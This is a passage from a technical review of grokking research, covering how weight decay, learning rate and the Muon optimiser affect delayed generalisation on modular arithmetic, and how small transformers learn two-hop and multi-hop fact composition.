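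That lower threshold probably depends on the length of the run and so isn't a fixed property of the network. If the delay grows as the decay weakens, there is always some level of decay below which the onset would come after a run of limited length had ended. In Pracher and colleagues' theory, the weakest sufficient decay is inversely proportional to the learning rate and to the length of the run. Verma's estimate for the small transformer was 0.0077, about half the first value, in a second set of 280 runs that covered four operations and lasted 10,000 epochs each. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) argues that in two-layer networks weight decay acts as a true threshold for the formation of the trigonometric structure, but a finite experiment can't distinguish a threshold from a very long delay.

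Failure above the upper limit is different because weight decay prevents the network from fitting its training data, so extra training doesn't help. Pracher and colleagues' theory also predicts a band just below this limit in which the network fits the training data but its useful features stop growing before they are strong enough to generalise.

The upper limit on weight decay depends heavily on the set-up. Manir and Rupa's SGD network failed to generalise at a decay of 0.002, while their transformer still generalised at 5 under AdamW. They stress that the transformer's best decay was 5,000 times larger, but part of that gap comes from the learning rates. At the best settings, AdamW removed 0.5 per cent of each weight per step and SGD removed 0.003 per cent, a ratio of about 170. The limit also depends on model size. At a decay of 1, Verma's small transformer generalised reliably, but one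 with 85 million weights had collapsed by epoch 3,000 (ten seeds for each size).

How long weight decay lasts also affects the onset. In *Critical Windows of Complexity Control* (2026), a two-layer transformer learning addition modulo 67 generalised near step 700 under constant weight decay, but at about step 3,500 when the decay acted only during a limited window.

### Delayed generalisation without weight decay

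Networks can generalise without weight decay, although the inverse law, taken literally, implies that they never do. Examples include the million-step run of Power and colleagues and the networks that Kumar and colleagues trained with plain gradient descent. *Statistical Vignettes on the Grokking Phenomenon* (Gning and Dohmatob, October 2026), a theoretical analysis, shows how this can happen in a model simple enough to solve on paper.

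Their task has nothing to do with arithmetic. Each example has a label of +1 or −1, one faint "core" feature equal to ε times the label, and $d$ random features unrelated to it. The core feature alone would classify everything correctly. The model's output is

$$f(x)=u\,v\,x_{\text{core}}+w\cdot z,$$

where $z$ holds the random features and $u$, $v$ and $w$ are weights. The weights in $w$ quickly exploit chance correlations between the random features and the training labels, so training accuracy rises early. The core feature lags behind because its influence depends on a product of two small weights, and each can grow only as fast as the other allows. With $n$ training examples, the delay is proportional to

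$$\frac{1}{2\varepsilon(1-d/n)}.$$

In their experiments with 400 examples and 360 random features, test accuracy rose long after training accuracy even without weight decay. Adding weight decay lengthened the delay because it also held back the core feature. For ε = 0.01, a weight decay of 0.001 kept test accuracy from reaching the 95 per cent target.

This is the opposite of what weight decay does in modular arithmetic, but the two results are compatible. When Gning and Dohmatob's model has fewer random features than examples, the random features cannot fit the labels exactly, and the remaining error trains the core feature. With more random features than examples, no error remains to train the core feature, and test accuracy stays at chance. A transformer that has memorised its equations is closer to this second case. Its loss never quite reaches zero, so the remaining error still drives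 learning, but only weakly. According to Pracher and colleagues, weight decay strengthens this effect by keeping the outputs short of their targets.

On this reading, delayed generalisation needs a useful feature that develops slowly and some remaining error to drive it. Weight decay is one source of that error, and usually the fastest in small transformers. The inverse law then holds only while weight decay determines the length of the delay. As λ approaches zero, a slower process determines it instead. Kim explicitly excludes grokking without weight decay from the theory. *Distributional Spectral Diagnostics for Localizing Grokking Transitions* (2026) reports results consistent with this reading for addition modulo 97. Transformers with a decay of 1 or 2 all generalised within 6,000 steps. Without decay, the network overfitted for a long time and then generalised slowly.

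### Raising the learning rate on demand

Weight decay shrinks the weights and makes each later update larger relative to them. Clare Lyle and colleagues at Google DeepMind separated these effects in *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* They define the effective learning rate as η/‖θ‖ for optimisers such as Adam and η/‖θ‖² for plain gradient descent, where η is the learning rate and ‖θ‖ is the overall size of the weights. Doubling the weights therefore halves the effective rate for Adam and quarters it for plain gradient descent. The definition is exact for networks whose output doesn't change when all their weights grow by the same factor, and approximate for others.

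The researchers trained a transformer with one attention block on a fifth of the addition table modulo 117 for a million steps, at many combinations of learning rate and weight decay. They let the weights grow or shrink freely in one set of runs and periodically rescaled them to their original size in the other. The rescaled networks generalised quickly and consistently across seeds, although their weights never became smaller overall. The networks without rescaling needed strong weight decay to do as well.

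In a further experiment, Lyle and colleagues controlled when generalisation began by temporarily raising the learning rate. They first trained networks at a rate too low for generalisation, in some cases for several hundred thousand steps. Raising the rate to 0.01 changed the networks' features and soon brought test accuracy to near perfect, while raising it to 0.001 did neither. Evidently, the earlier training had not been bringing the networks closer to generalising, or at least not fast enough to matter.

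Total weight size alone cannot explain these results, because if networks could generalise only once their weights became small enough, the rescaled networks should not have generalised. Manir and Rupa had found evidence for such a critical size. In five networks of the same width, with one seed each, the typical weight at onset was close to 0.022. Two of these networks had the same weight decay and differed only in their activation function, the non-linear step inside each layer. They reached the onset at almost the same weight size, though one took 54,000 steps after memorising and the other 180,000. This pattern may well hold when weight decay drives generalisation, but the rescaled networks show that generalisation doesn't always require the weights to shrink to a critical size.

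Circuit efficiency is harder to rule out, because a network whose weights have a fixed total size could still shift weight from a memorising circuit to a generalising one. The size of particular weights clearly matters. When Lyle and colleagues added layer normalisation, which rescales the inputs to each layer, networks with a fixed total weight size stopped generalising altogether. The normalised inputs to the attention layer were so large that each position attended too narrowly, and these networks could not correct this. Applying weight decay only to the scale parameters of the normalisation layers restored generalisation. Lyle and colleagues used this modified network in the experiment where they chose the moment of onset.

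### What Muon changes

Tveit, Remseth and Skogvold (2025), in *Muon Optimizer Accelerates Grokking*, compared Muon with AdamW at equal weight decay on small tasks, mostly arithmetic modulo 97. Test accuracy first reached 95 per cent after an average of 102.9 epochs with Muon and 153.1 with AdamW. These averages pool all the tasks and three versions of the function that turns scores into probabilities. Tveit and colleagues ran several seeds for each condition but did not report how many. They attributed the faster learning to both the equalised updates and the way Muon scales them, but did not test the two separately.

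Wang (2026), in *The Active Ingredient in Muon's Grokking*, did test them separately, in July 2026. For a weight matrix $W$ with gradient $G_t$ at step $t$, the update is

$$B_t=\mu B_{t-1}+G_t,\qquad O_t=\mathrm{NS}(B_t),\qquad W_t=W_{t-1}-\eta\gamma O_t.$$

The first equation accumulates gradients in a running sum $B_t$, with the momentum μ fixing how much of the past it keeps. The second orthogonalises that sum, which brings every singular value to about 1. Suppose the running sum has three directions with strengths 10, 1 and 0.1. An ordinary gradient step would move the weights a hundred times further along the first direction than along the third, whereas Muon moves them equally far along all three. The last equation applies the update with a scale factor

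$$\gamma=\sqrt{\max(1,\,n_{\text{out}}/n_{\text{in}})},$$

which differs from 1 only for matrices with more outputs than inputs.

NS stands for the Newton–Schulz iteration. Each round replaces a singular value $s$ with $as+bs^3+cs^5$, for fixed constants $a$, $b$ and $c$ that bring it closer to 1. Muon normally uses five rounds. It trains only the matrices inside the network, while AdamW trains the embeddings (the vectors that represent the input symbols) and the output layer.

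Wang trained a one-layer transformer on 40 per cent of the addition table modulo 97, with five seeds for each variant and a learning rate of 0.001. The last column gives the step after which accuracy stayed at or above 95 per cent until the end of the run.

| Variant | First crossing of 95% (steps) | Sustained from (steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Full Muon | 1,856 | 1,856 |
| Orthogonalisation alone | 1,744 | 1,744 |
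| Scaling alone | 3,088 | 4,932 |
| AdamW | 2,372 | 4,488 |

Orthogonalisation accounts for the whole gain, and removing the scaling did not reduce it. A plausible reason is that the directions needed for the general method receive only weak gradients once the training answers are right, and Muon amplifies weak directions. Wang did not measure this, but found that at onset the largest singular value in the weights was 5.5 with Muon and 15.9 with AdamW. AdamW had also concentrated the embeddings on a few frequencies, as in the circuit that Nanda and colleagues described, while Muon had spread them over nearly all frequencies. The frequency measure is too coarse to show whether Muon's networks add by a different method.

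The optimisers ranked in the same order on multiplication as on addition, but not on subtraction. There, AdamW took 5,850 steps and all five runs succeeded, whereas full Muon took 8,925 steps and one run did not succeed within the 15,000 allowed. Wang attributes the slowdown to the scale factor, and removing it cut the time to 6,230 steps. This is still slightly slower than AdamW, although Wang states that the variants without scaling beat it. Muon's advantage on addition does not necessarily extend even to a closely related operation.

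### Reaching 95 per cent and staying there

Defining the onset as the first time a model reaches a threshold favours an optimiser that reaches it and then falls back. In Wang's addition experiment, AdamW took 28 per cent longer than full Muon to first reach 95 per cent, but well over twice as long to reach it and stay there.

Which optimiser ranks as faster can also depend on how onset is measured. Wang tried a variant of Muon that needs less computation, with no scale factor and one Newton–Schulz round instead of five, which equalises the directions only roughly. Over eight seeds, it first crossed 95 per cent accuracy after 1,395 steps on average, against 1,750 for full Muon. In six of the eight runs, however, accuracy later collapsed, in some cases to between 23 and 38 per cent. The variant's sustained onset came at step 3,800, while full Muon's was still at 1,750.

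Learning rate also matters here. In a sweep with four seeds per setting, raising it tenfold, from 0.0003 to 0.003, moved AdamW's first crossing from step 6,750 to step 838, close to what the inverse law predicts. The sustained onset did not improve; it came at about step 7,600 with the low rate and 7,800 with the high one. At the lowest rate, the one-round variant was stable and faster than full Muon.

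A sustained onset also has a weakness. It depends on when the experimenter stops, because a run that looks stable may have ended before a relapse. In the same sweep, at a learning rate of 0.001, full Muon did not settle until step 4,744, though the main experiment had shown no relapse at that rate.

### Losing the ability again

In *Post-Grokking Collapse at the Representation–Readout Interface in Muon-Trained Transformers* (August 2026), Janati, El Maghraoui and Belfatmi trained a one-block transformer without normalisation layers on 30 per cent of the addition table modulo 113, for up to 100,000 steps. Across five seeds, the median onset was step 5,400 for Muon and 8,300 for AdamW. The comparison is uneven because they chose the fastest stable setting for AdamW but the fastest overall for Muon, which had no stable setting. With the fastest setting for each, onset came at step 5,400 for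 Muon and 6,300 for AdamW.

All nine Muon settings generalised, but all later lost accuracy, one of them falling to 0.78 per cent. Seven of the eleven AdamW settings generalised, and four of those seven then collapsed, more severely at higher learning rates. In the five-seed comparison, accuracy fell below 95 per cent in at least 137 evaluations of each Muon run, compared with one or two evaluations in four of the five AdamW runs.

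The features of the collapsed networks could still be used for addition. Janati and colleagues took the weights from just before and just after a collapse and exchanged parts of them. The readout (the last layer, which turns features into scores for the answers) from before the collapse still got 91 to 100 per cent of answers right with the features from after it, while the later readout failed with the earlier features. When they fitted a fresh readout to the features of a collapsed network, using training examples only, it answered at least 98 per cent of unseen questions correctly.

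They traced the damage to a small change in the readout that the features had magnified. Write $h$ for a question's features, μ for their average over the training set (not the momentum above) and ΔW for the change in the readout. The change in the scores is

$$\Delta W h=\Delta W(h-\mu)+\Delta W\mu.$$

The second term is the same for every question. By the time of the collapse, the average μ had grown so large that even a small ΔW pushed all questions towards the same few answers. In one run, this term alone cut test accuracy from 96 to 32 per cent, almost exactly the drop the full update caused.

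Rounding errors contributed to the collapses. When the loss is nearly zero, standard 32-bit arithmetic computes its gradient inaccurately. Cutting Muon's learning rate tenfold had not prevented any collapses, but after the researchers corrected the gradient from step 6,000 onwards in five runs, none collapsed up to step 100,000, and measured test accuracy never fell below 98.8 per cent. However, all four runs with an added normalisation layer still collapsed despite accurate gradients from the start, this time because of updates to the embeddings.

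Verma's transformers, trained with AdamW, also lost accuracy late in training. Of 20 runs that lasted 20,000 epochs, four no longer generalised at the end, and all four had a weight decay of 0.5 or more. The usual description of grokking as a late jump to a permanent plateau partly reflects when researchers stopped training.

### How often does a network generalise?

When some runs never reach the threshold, the average onset of the others is misleading, so the share of runs that succeed is more informative. In Verma's set of 280 runs, seven of 40 generalised at a weight decay of 0.003, and all 40 did at 0.07. Subtraction was again the hardest operation, with a success rate of 49 per cent against at least 70 per cent for the other three. Verma also found the dependence on weight decay in three architectures other than transformers, with 70 runs each and weight decay thresholds from 0.014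 to 0.051.

*Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile* (Ootani, 2026) reports nearly every result as a rate over ten or more seeds. The network is a two-layer transformer with 11,856 weights, and the tasks are sums and products modulo 10 or less. A run counts as a success if its accuracy on unseen questions ever reaches 70 per cent. As weight decay increased, the success rate rose from 20 to 90 per cent and then fell to zero. In many of these runs, accuracy on unseen questions closely followed training accuracy, so the rates measure how often the network generalised more than how often it did so after a long delay.

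Ootani also repeated runs with the same seed on a different number of processor threads, which changes only the order in which numbers are added and therefore how they are rounded. This reversed the outcome in 49 of 300 pairs of runs, and moving from an ordinary processor to a graphics processor reversed it in 19 of 100. Neither change had a detectable effect on the overall success rate. Ootani's early single runs had suggested that graphics processors suppress grokking and that one task was too hard for the network. Runs with more seeds refuted the first idea. On the hard task, none of ten runs succeeded with about 8 per cent of the possible questions in the training set, but the network learned the task almost perfectly with 40 per cent.

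Even with ten seeds, the rate has a margin of error of 15 to 30 percentage points. Comparisons of architectures need particular care because each network may need its own settings. In one of Manir and Rupa's experiments, four-layer networks without attention failed in all five runs, while two-layer networks succeeded in four of five. The failures were not due to depth alone, because wider four-layer networks with a higher learning rate and a quarter of the weight decay succeeded in all five runs. When Manir and Rupa gave the transformer and the simpler network the best weight decay from their sweeps, the transformer's average delay was 1.9 times the simpler network's, but the ratio is uncertain because the transformer's five runs varied so much.

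## Combining two facts: composition and comparison

A network that has learned the rule for modular addition no longer needs the answers it memorised. But a network that answers questions about facts has to store those facts whatever method it uses, because nothing about Michelle implies that she was born in 1964. The general method is to look up two stored facts in turn. The length of the delay therefore depends on how much the network has to store, and whether it can answer a new combination at all depends on where in the network each fact is stored.

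### A slow climb

Wang and colleagues built an invented world of 2,000 entities and 200 relations. Each entity is the subject of 20 atomic facts, which link it by different relations to randomly chosen entities, for a total of 40,000. An atomic fact is a sequence of three symbols, such as Barack, wife, Michelle. A combined fact has four, such as Barack, wife, born, 1964. The network has to predict only the last symbol of each sequence. The bridge is the entity that connects the two atomic facts, here Michelle. The combined training examples use 38,000 of the atomic facts, and the other 2,000 are the never-combined facts.

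The inferred-to-atomic ratio, φ, is the number of inferred facts in training divided by the number of atomic facts they derive from. In the main run, φ was 7.2, with 273,600 inferred facts. The network was an eight-layer GPT-2-style transformer trained with AdamW. It fitted more than 99 per cent of its training set by about step 14,000, after roughly 23 passes through the data. Up to then, its accuracy on held-out combinations had never exceeded 9.2 per cent. It took about 700,000 steps, roughly 50 times as long, to reach near-perfect accuracy on those combinations.

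In *Opening the Black Box*, a survey of multi-step reasoning, Pan, Liang and colleagues (2026) cite this work as evidence that such reasoning appears suddenly. The delay is long, but the climb looks steep only on a logarithmic time axis, as in the division run of Power and colleagues. Memorising takes up the first 2 per cent of the run. Held-out accuracy then improves over the other 98 per cent, by an average of about 1.3 percentage points per 10,000 steps. On a logarithmic axis starting at step 1, the same climb fits into the last 29 per cent of the width. An average can hide a steeper stretch, but Wang and colleagues describe the changes inside the network during this period as smooth.

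### More combined examples per fact

Raising φ with the number of entities fixed makes the network generalise sooner. At φ = 18, accuracy on held-out combinations reached 96.7 per cent before training accuracy had levelled off, leaving hardly any delay. Fitting the training set took slightly longer at higher ratios, but never more than 25,000 steps, so the delay shrank because generalisation came sooner.

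A higher φ also means a larger training set. To separate the two effects, Wang and colleagues held φ at 9 and varied the number of entities. The gap between the training and held-out curves stayed roughly constant. They concluded that the distribution of the training data, not its quantity, determines how a network generalises, and proposed this as a correction to theories based on a critical dataset size.

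This conclusion depends on how training time is measured. Wang and colleagues plotted these runs against passes through the data, and a pass through twice as much data takes twice as many steps. When training is measured in steps, the onset still comes later with more entities.

The experiments also leave open whether φ itself matters or the share of possible combinations included in training. Each of the 38,000 facts leads to an entity with about 19 usable facts of its own, giving about 722,000 possible combinations. The training set covers 38 per cent of them at φ = 7.2 and 95 per cent at φ = 18. Adding entities while holding φ fixed also leaves this share unchanged. In modular arithmetic, the share of the table used for training had a similar effect on the delay. Separating the two explanations would require varying the number of facts per entity.

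Other changes mattered less. Larger networks needed fewer steps at each of three ratios but otherwise behaved the same way. Giving every entity a two-symbol name, with many entities sharing a first or last name, delayed generalisation but didn't prevent it.

### One lookup in the lower layers, another in the upper

Wang and colleagues used two methods to find out how the trained network combines facts. The logit lens passes a state from the middle of the network through the output layer to show which symbol the state most resembles. Causal tracing replaces that state with the corresponding one from a different question and checks whether the answer changes.

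For the question "Barack, wife, born", the lower layers look up Barack's wife, and by layer 5 the state at the "wife" position represents Michelle. The state at the "born" position just carries that relation forward. The upper layers combine the two to look up Michelle's year of birth and produce 1964.

The logit lens showed the bridge in layer 5 throughout the delay, but the bridge's influence on the answer grew. When the network had only just fitted its training set, replacing the state that represents Michelle hardly ever changed the answer, but by the end it often did. This suggests that the network at first mapped the three symbols directly to a memorised answer, and that the upper layers learned the second lookup gradually.

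*How does Transformer Learn Implicit Reasoning?* (Ye, Yao and colleagues, 2025) explains why the bridge is there so early. Since no position can draw on later ones, the state at "wife" is the same whether or not "born" follows. Training on the atomic fact already pushes that state towards Michelle. Finding the bridge inside a network is therefore weak evidence that the network uses it to answer combined questions.

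### Counting what each method stores

The two-hop circuit needs some facts twice, once in the lower layers for the first lookup and once in the upper layers for the second. For $N$ atomic facts, that makes at most $2N$ stored items. A memorising network stores the $N$ atomic facts and a separate answer for each of the $φN$ inferred facts. It therefore stores at least

$$\frac{N+φN}{2N}=\frac{1+φ}{2}$$

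times as many items. The table gives the figures for $N$ = 38,000, leaving out the never-combined facts, which add the same number to both methods.

| φ | Inferred facts in training | Items stored by memorising | Items stored by the two-hop circuit (at most) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7.2 | 273,600 | 311,600 | 76,000 | 4.1 |
| 9 | 342,000 | 380,000 | 76,000 | 5.0 |
| 18 | 684,000 | 722,000 | 76,000 | 9.5 |

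Wang and colleagues use this count to apply circuit efficiency, an idea from work on modular arithmetic. Weight decay favours the method that needs less weight, and the advantage of the two-hop circuit grows with φ. The number of entities cancels out of the ratio, which would explain why it had little effect on the gap. This also makes the conflict with a critical dataset size less serious than it looks, because the two-hop circuit has to grow with the number of facts, unlike the trigonometric circuit for modular addition.

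If this account is right, stronger weight decay should speed up generalisation, and Wang and colleagues found that it did at φ = 9. The time scale is also plausible. With their learning rate of 0.0001 and a decay of 0.1, a weight that receives no other updates halves in about 69,000 steps. Memorising takes about a fifth of this halving time, and the delay in the main run lasts about ten times the halving time.

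The number of stored items is only a stand-in for weight size, which Varma and colleagues measured directly for modular addition. Johnston, Sanz and Belrose (2025) tested the count another way in *Examining Two Hop Reasoning Through Information Content Scaling*. They trained networks with 250,000 to 15 million weights on questions about fictional people, and estimated from the remaining loss how much information each network held. Earlier work had put the limit at about 2 bits per weight. The results fitted this limit far better assuming that the network learns each fact twice than assuming that it learns each fact once or memorises every combined answer. Johnston and colleagues don't regard this as conclusive, partly because their networks stored only about 1.6 bits per weight on single facts.

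They also found a case in which small networks did not learn the more efficient method. When the researchers cut the number of relations between people from 17 to 4, each combined question came up 2.5 times as often in training as each atomic one. Small networks used up their capacity memorising combined answers, learned little about the atomic facts and never generalised, although combining facts would have given them a lower loss. Johnston and colleagues suggest that these networks were stuck because they had no spare capacity to learn the atomic facts without first getting worse at the combined questions.

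### Why comparison works for facts never combined in training

Wang and colleagues continued training for 2 million steps, but accuracy stayed at zero on questions that combined two facts, each of which had appeared in training only on its own. The first lookup worked, and layer 5 represented the correct bridge and carried the second relation forward, as it did for other questions. But the upper layers had no copy of the second fact. In training, the network needed this fact only to answer direct questions, which the lower layers could handle. A second copy would not have reduced the training loss, and weight decay would have penalised it.

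The same kind of network did much better at comparing facts. In this task, 1,000 entities each have a value for 20 attributes, such as age, and the network has to answer whether one entity is younger than, older than or the same age as another. The combined examples left out 10 per cent of the atomic facts. At φ = 7.2, generalisation again came long after the network had fitted its training set, but this time it extended to the facts that had been left out.

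Composition and comparison differ in the order of their lookups. The network must identify Barack's wife before it can look up her birth year, but it can look up two people's ages at the same time to compare them. Wang and colleagues found that the lower layers retrieved the two values in parallel, each at the position of its own entity, and the upper layers compared them. Comparison therefore needs only one copy of each fact, in the lower layers, and a fact that appeared in training only on its own is already stored there.

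Parallel lookup also supported inference in a harder version of the task, where the researchers removed some entities' attribute values from the training data and supplied only comparisons between those entities and others. The network reached 99.3 per cent accuracy on new comparisons between two such entities, where guessing would give 33.3 per cent. It had inferred most of the missing values from the comparisons.

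### Each position needs its own training examples

Each question in Wang and colleagues' composition test paired two never-combined facts, so the test could not show which fact caused the failure. Ye and colleagues used the same numbers of entities, relations and combined examples, but added questions that paired a never-combined fact with an ordinary one. Their network first memorised its training set, then learned to answer held-out combinations, and later learned to answer questions in which only the first fact was never-combined. It did not learn to answer questions in which the second fact was never-combined.

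To find out what the second position requires, the researchers took some ordinary facts and removed every training question that used them second. The network was still trained on these facts on their own and in first position. It failed the test questions that needed them second but did no worse on the others. The more often a fact appeared second in training, the earlier the network could use it there. A higher φ gives each fact more such appearances, which may be another reason it shortens the delay.

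A network trained on combined questions alone, without atomic facts, still learned to answer held-out combinations, but considerably later. According to Ye and colleagues, atomic facts speed up learning because they push the state at the first relation towards a recognisable bridge, which leaves fewer possible representations to search through.

The same effect explains the third stage. Suppose one never-combined fact and several ordinary facts all lead to Michelle. At first, the never-combined fact produces a somewhat different internal state from the others. As training continues, the states become more alike, until the upper layers can use the never-combined fact's state as they use the rest. This happened when 80 per cent of the atomic facts were ordinary, but not when only 50 or 30 per cent were. Ye and colleagues call the success illusory because it depends on this overlap. The answers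 are correct, but they are not evidence of a rule that works for any stored fact in any position.

Johnston and colleagues found an even stricter limit. Their networks could use a fact in the first or second position only if combined training questions had used it in that same position. The networks were close to their storage limits, which may have left less room for the slow third stage, but nobody has tested this explanation.

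### Using the same layers twice

If the second lookup fails because the upper layers lack the fact, sharing weights between the two halves of the network should help. Wang and colleagues tried this at φ = 12.6 by making the last four layers identical to the first four. The network learned to combine facts that were never combined in training, though much later than it learned held-out combinations.

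*Loop, Think, & Generalize* (Kohli, Parthasarathy and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this at φ = 7.2 with a network that applies the same block of four layers repeatedly. With two applications, the network took about 7,000 passes through the training data to generalise to facts it had never combined in training. With four, it took about 2,000. An ordinary eight-layer network, which does the same amount of computation as two applications of the block, failed completely.

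Sharing weights is not enough when combined examples are scarce. In *DiscoLoop*, Fu, Guo and colleagues (2026) trained a network of this kind with only two combined examples per atomic fact, all drawn from one set of 500 entities. The network saw facts about a separate set of entities only on their own. It reached 71.1 per cent on held-out combinations from the first set but only 8.3 per cent on combinations from the second.

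After the first pass through the layers, the network already gave the correct bridge a probability of almost 1. But its internal state was quite unlike the bridge's embedding, the vector that represents the same entity when it appears as an input. The cosine similarity between the two was only about 0.3, where 1 means that vectors point the same way. The layers had learned to look up facts from embeddings, but now received this different vector. When Fu and colleagues mixed the state in roughly equal parts with the embedding of the most probable entity, accuracy on both tests rose to nearly 100 per cent without further training.

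So the second lookup needs both access to the fact and a bridge in a form it can use. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024), in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, reached a compatible result. They trained a language model so that it stored the facts for the first lookup in earlier layers than those for the second, but it still failed to combine them.

Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Latent Fact Composition under Next-Token Training*, built a network that passes the bridge to the second round as an embedding. When they trained it to predict only the answer, as in the other small-network experiments on composition, one version reached 99 per cent accuracy on facts it had never seen combined and stayed there. When they trained the same version to predict every word, as language models do, its accuracy peaked at an average of 78 per cent over six seeds and then fell to 49 per cent. The network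 could still recall each fact on its own and usually found the bridge, but it increasingly failed at the second lookup. Zhang and Chen could not explain why. Networks trained on modular addition with some of the optimisers also failed to keep an ability they had acquired.

### Changing the examples instead of the network

Wang and colleagues attributed the failure on never-combined facts to the design of standard transformers, which cannot use the same stored facts at different depths. Venuto and Venuto (2026), in *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers*, kept the standard design and changed the training data. They presented each atomic fact both in its usual form and with a meaningless placeholder in front, so "Michelle, born, 1964" also appeared as "placeholder, Michelle, born, 1964". This put "Michelle" in the position where the network normally works out the bridge, and "born" in the position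 where it normally finds the second relation.

With 200 entities, 20 relations and φ = 12.6, the network eventually answered all the questions about facts it had never seen in a combined example. On the original data, its accuracy stayed near zero.

Venuto and Venuto removed parts of the new data to test what the method depends on. When only the never-combined facts had the placeholder form, the network failed on them. They suggest that ordinary facts have to appear in both the placeholder form and combined questions, because this connects the new form to the lookup that the network uses for combined questions. When they gave the placeholder form to only some of the never-combined facts, the network succeeded only partly. Without any combined examples, it could not answer held-out combinations either.

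This shows that a standard transformer can combine such facts, though the evidence comes mainly from a small and unusually dense world in which every entity has every relation. In the original world of 2,000 entities, accuracy on never-combined facts rose later and was still imperfect when training ended. The method also requires the experimenter to know where the second lookup happens, which is much harder with ordinary text.

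### Is the long wait worthwhile?

He, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Grokking Worthwhile?*, asked whether a network that generalises after a long delay is any better than one that does so quickly. They trained weight-sharing transformers on facts about 2,000 entities, at φ = 18. At that ratio, models generalise to held-out combinations with little delay, so they used "grokking" to mean late success on facts never combined in training.

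One network fitted its training set after about 100,000 steps. By about step 300,000 it consistently found the right bridge for questions about never-combined facts, but its answers became reliable only after a million steps. He, Zhang and colleagues gave a second network additional training questions that paired each fact needed for the test with ordinary facts, in both positions, but did not include the test questions themselves. This network answered the test questions correctly within 300,000 steps, and all its correct answers came with the right bridge in the intermediate layers.

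From this they argue that late generalisation gradually connects the remaining facts to a path the network already has for combining ordinary facts, rather than creating a new way of reasoning. However, the two training times are not fully comparable. The extra questions turn never-combined facts into combined ones, so the second network faced the easier test of held-out combinations. The result shows that suitable examples can replace 700,000 steps of training, but the slower network may have achieved more in that time.

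A third network received extra questions only for facts in the second position. Its accuracy curve looked like grokking, but the correct bridge did not appear in its intermediate layers. He, Zhang and colleagues call this "fake grokking". The stronger evidence for that label is that the network later failed to combine new facts with old ones. A missing bridge is weak evidence on its own, because Johnston and colleagues could barely detect the bridge even in networks that generalised, and Ye and colleagues trained a network that stopped representing it in readable form while its accuracy on held-out combinations continued to rise.

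In that later test, the networks were trained on 2,000 new facts, alongside 8,000 old facts and the combined questions that could be formed from them. Networks that used the bridge could often combine a new fact with an old one immediately if the new fact came first. If it came second, they still found the bridge but could not complete the answer without another long period of training or many more combined examples. The network that had generalised slowly and the one trained with extra questions had the same strengths and weaknesses here, so generalising slowly brought no visible advantage.

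He, Zhang and colleagues limit their conclusions to weight-sharing networks, so they do not overturn Wang and colleagues' findings in standard ones. The evidence for two successive lookups still stands. So does the finding that networks fail under ordinary training when the second fact was never combined with another, which Ye and colleagues and Kohli and colleagues both reproduced. More combined examples per fact shorten the delay, whether the cause is φ or coverage. But the claim that transformers learn to combine facts "only through grokking" is too strong even for Wang and colleagues' networks, since the delay almost disappeared at φ = 18. Their explanation of the failure on never-combined facts also needs qualifying. Sharing weights helps, but standard networks can succeed with differently arranged data, and networks that share weights can still fail when a new fact comes second.

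## Longer chains of reasoning and the value of easy examples

Answering "Who is the instructor of the teacher of Jennifer?" requires combining two facts. Each fact in such a chain is a hop, and every extra hop multiplies the number of possible questions by the number of relations. In *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, Yao, Du and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on questions of two, three and four hops to find out how much more training data longer chains need. The models had to name the answer in a single pass, without writing down the people in between.

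### Ten times the data for each extra hop

The larger of their two invented worlds has 500 people in five tiers of 100. Each of 20 relations links every person below the top tier to a randomly chosen person in the next tier up. Every question starts from someone in the bottom tier, which gives 100 × 20² = 40,000 possible two-hop questions, 800,000 three-hop questions and 16 million four-hop questions.

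The network was a 12-layer GPT-2-style transformer with random starting weights. Its training data contained every atomic fact as an ordinary sentence, plus a random sample of questions with their answers. The sample was 20,000 questions for two hops, and Yao and colleagues tried up to 100 times as many for longer chains. They counted a task as learned if accuracy on held-out questions, averaged over three seeds, exceeded 80 per cent.

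| Hops | Possible questions | Smallest sufficient training set | Share of all questions | Accuracy | Accuracy with half as many |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | 20,000 | 50% | 99.9% | not tested |
| 3 | 800,000 | 200,000 | 25% | 94.6% | 4.9% |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | 2,000,000 | 12.5% | 100% | 6.3% |

The number of questions needed grows tenfold with each hop, while the share of all possible questions halves. No fixed number, share or inferred-to-atomic ratio (φ) would therefore predict success at every chain length. The ratio is 5 for the two-hop questions, which derive from the 4,000 atomic facts about people in the two lowest tiers, and 250 for the four-hop questions, which derive from 8,000 facts about people in the four lowest tiers. In the smaller world, with 250 people and 10 relations, three hops needed 5 times as many questions as two hops, and four hops needed 20 times as many.

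Yao and colleagues describe this growth as exponential, but three chain lengths are few to base a growth law on, and they never looked for the smallest two-hop training set that works. Longer chains did need more data, though, and using larger networks did not help. In the smaller world, networks with up to 770 million weights needed the same multiples. The last two columns of the table also show that accuracy jumps as the amount of data increases. Doubling the four-hop training set raised accuracy from 6 per cent, where guessing would give 1 per cent, to 100 per cent.

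The onset also came earlier with more data. In one run with 400,000 three-hop questions, accuracy reached 100 per cent by step 5,000. With 200,000 questions, it was only about 10 per cent at that step, even though the network had seen each question about twice as often.

Some of the failed runs might have succeeded if they had continued for longer. The four-hop runs in the larger world lasted 40,000 steps and all the others 20,000. At these learning rates, weight decay alone would halve a weight fewer than two times in 40,000 steps. The delay in the main two-hop experiment of Wang, Yue and colleagues was long enough for about ten halvings. So the table shows how much data produces an onset within a fairly short run, and a much longer run might succeed with less.

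### Too many combinations

A four-hop question is harder than a two-hop question because it combines more facts and because there are 160,000 possible sequences of relations for each starting person, compared with 400. To separate these effects, Yao and colleagues limited the relations allowed in the first two hops of the four-hop questions and left all 20 available in the last two.

When the researchers allowed only one relation in each of the first two hops, the base amount of 20,000 questions was enough, a hundredth of the usual requirement. The requirement rose quickly as they allowed more relations. Every question still contained four facts, so they concluded that most of the data requirement comes from the number of combinations.

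The count is consistent with this explanation, because the strictest limit leaves 100 × 1 × 1 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 possible questions, exactly as many as in the two-hop task. But the limit may also shorten the chain, which would weaken the test. If the first two relations never vary, the network can memorise which person lies two hops above each of the 100 starting people and treat this as a single lookup.

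### One lookup after another

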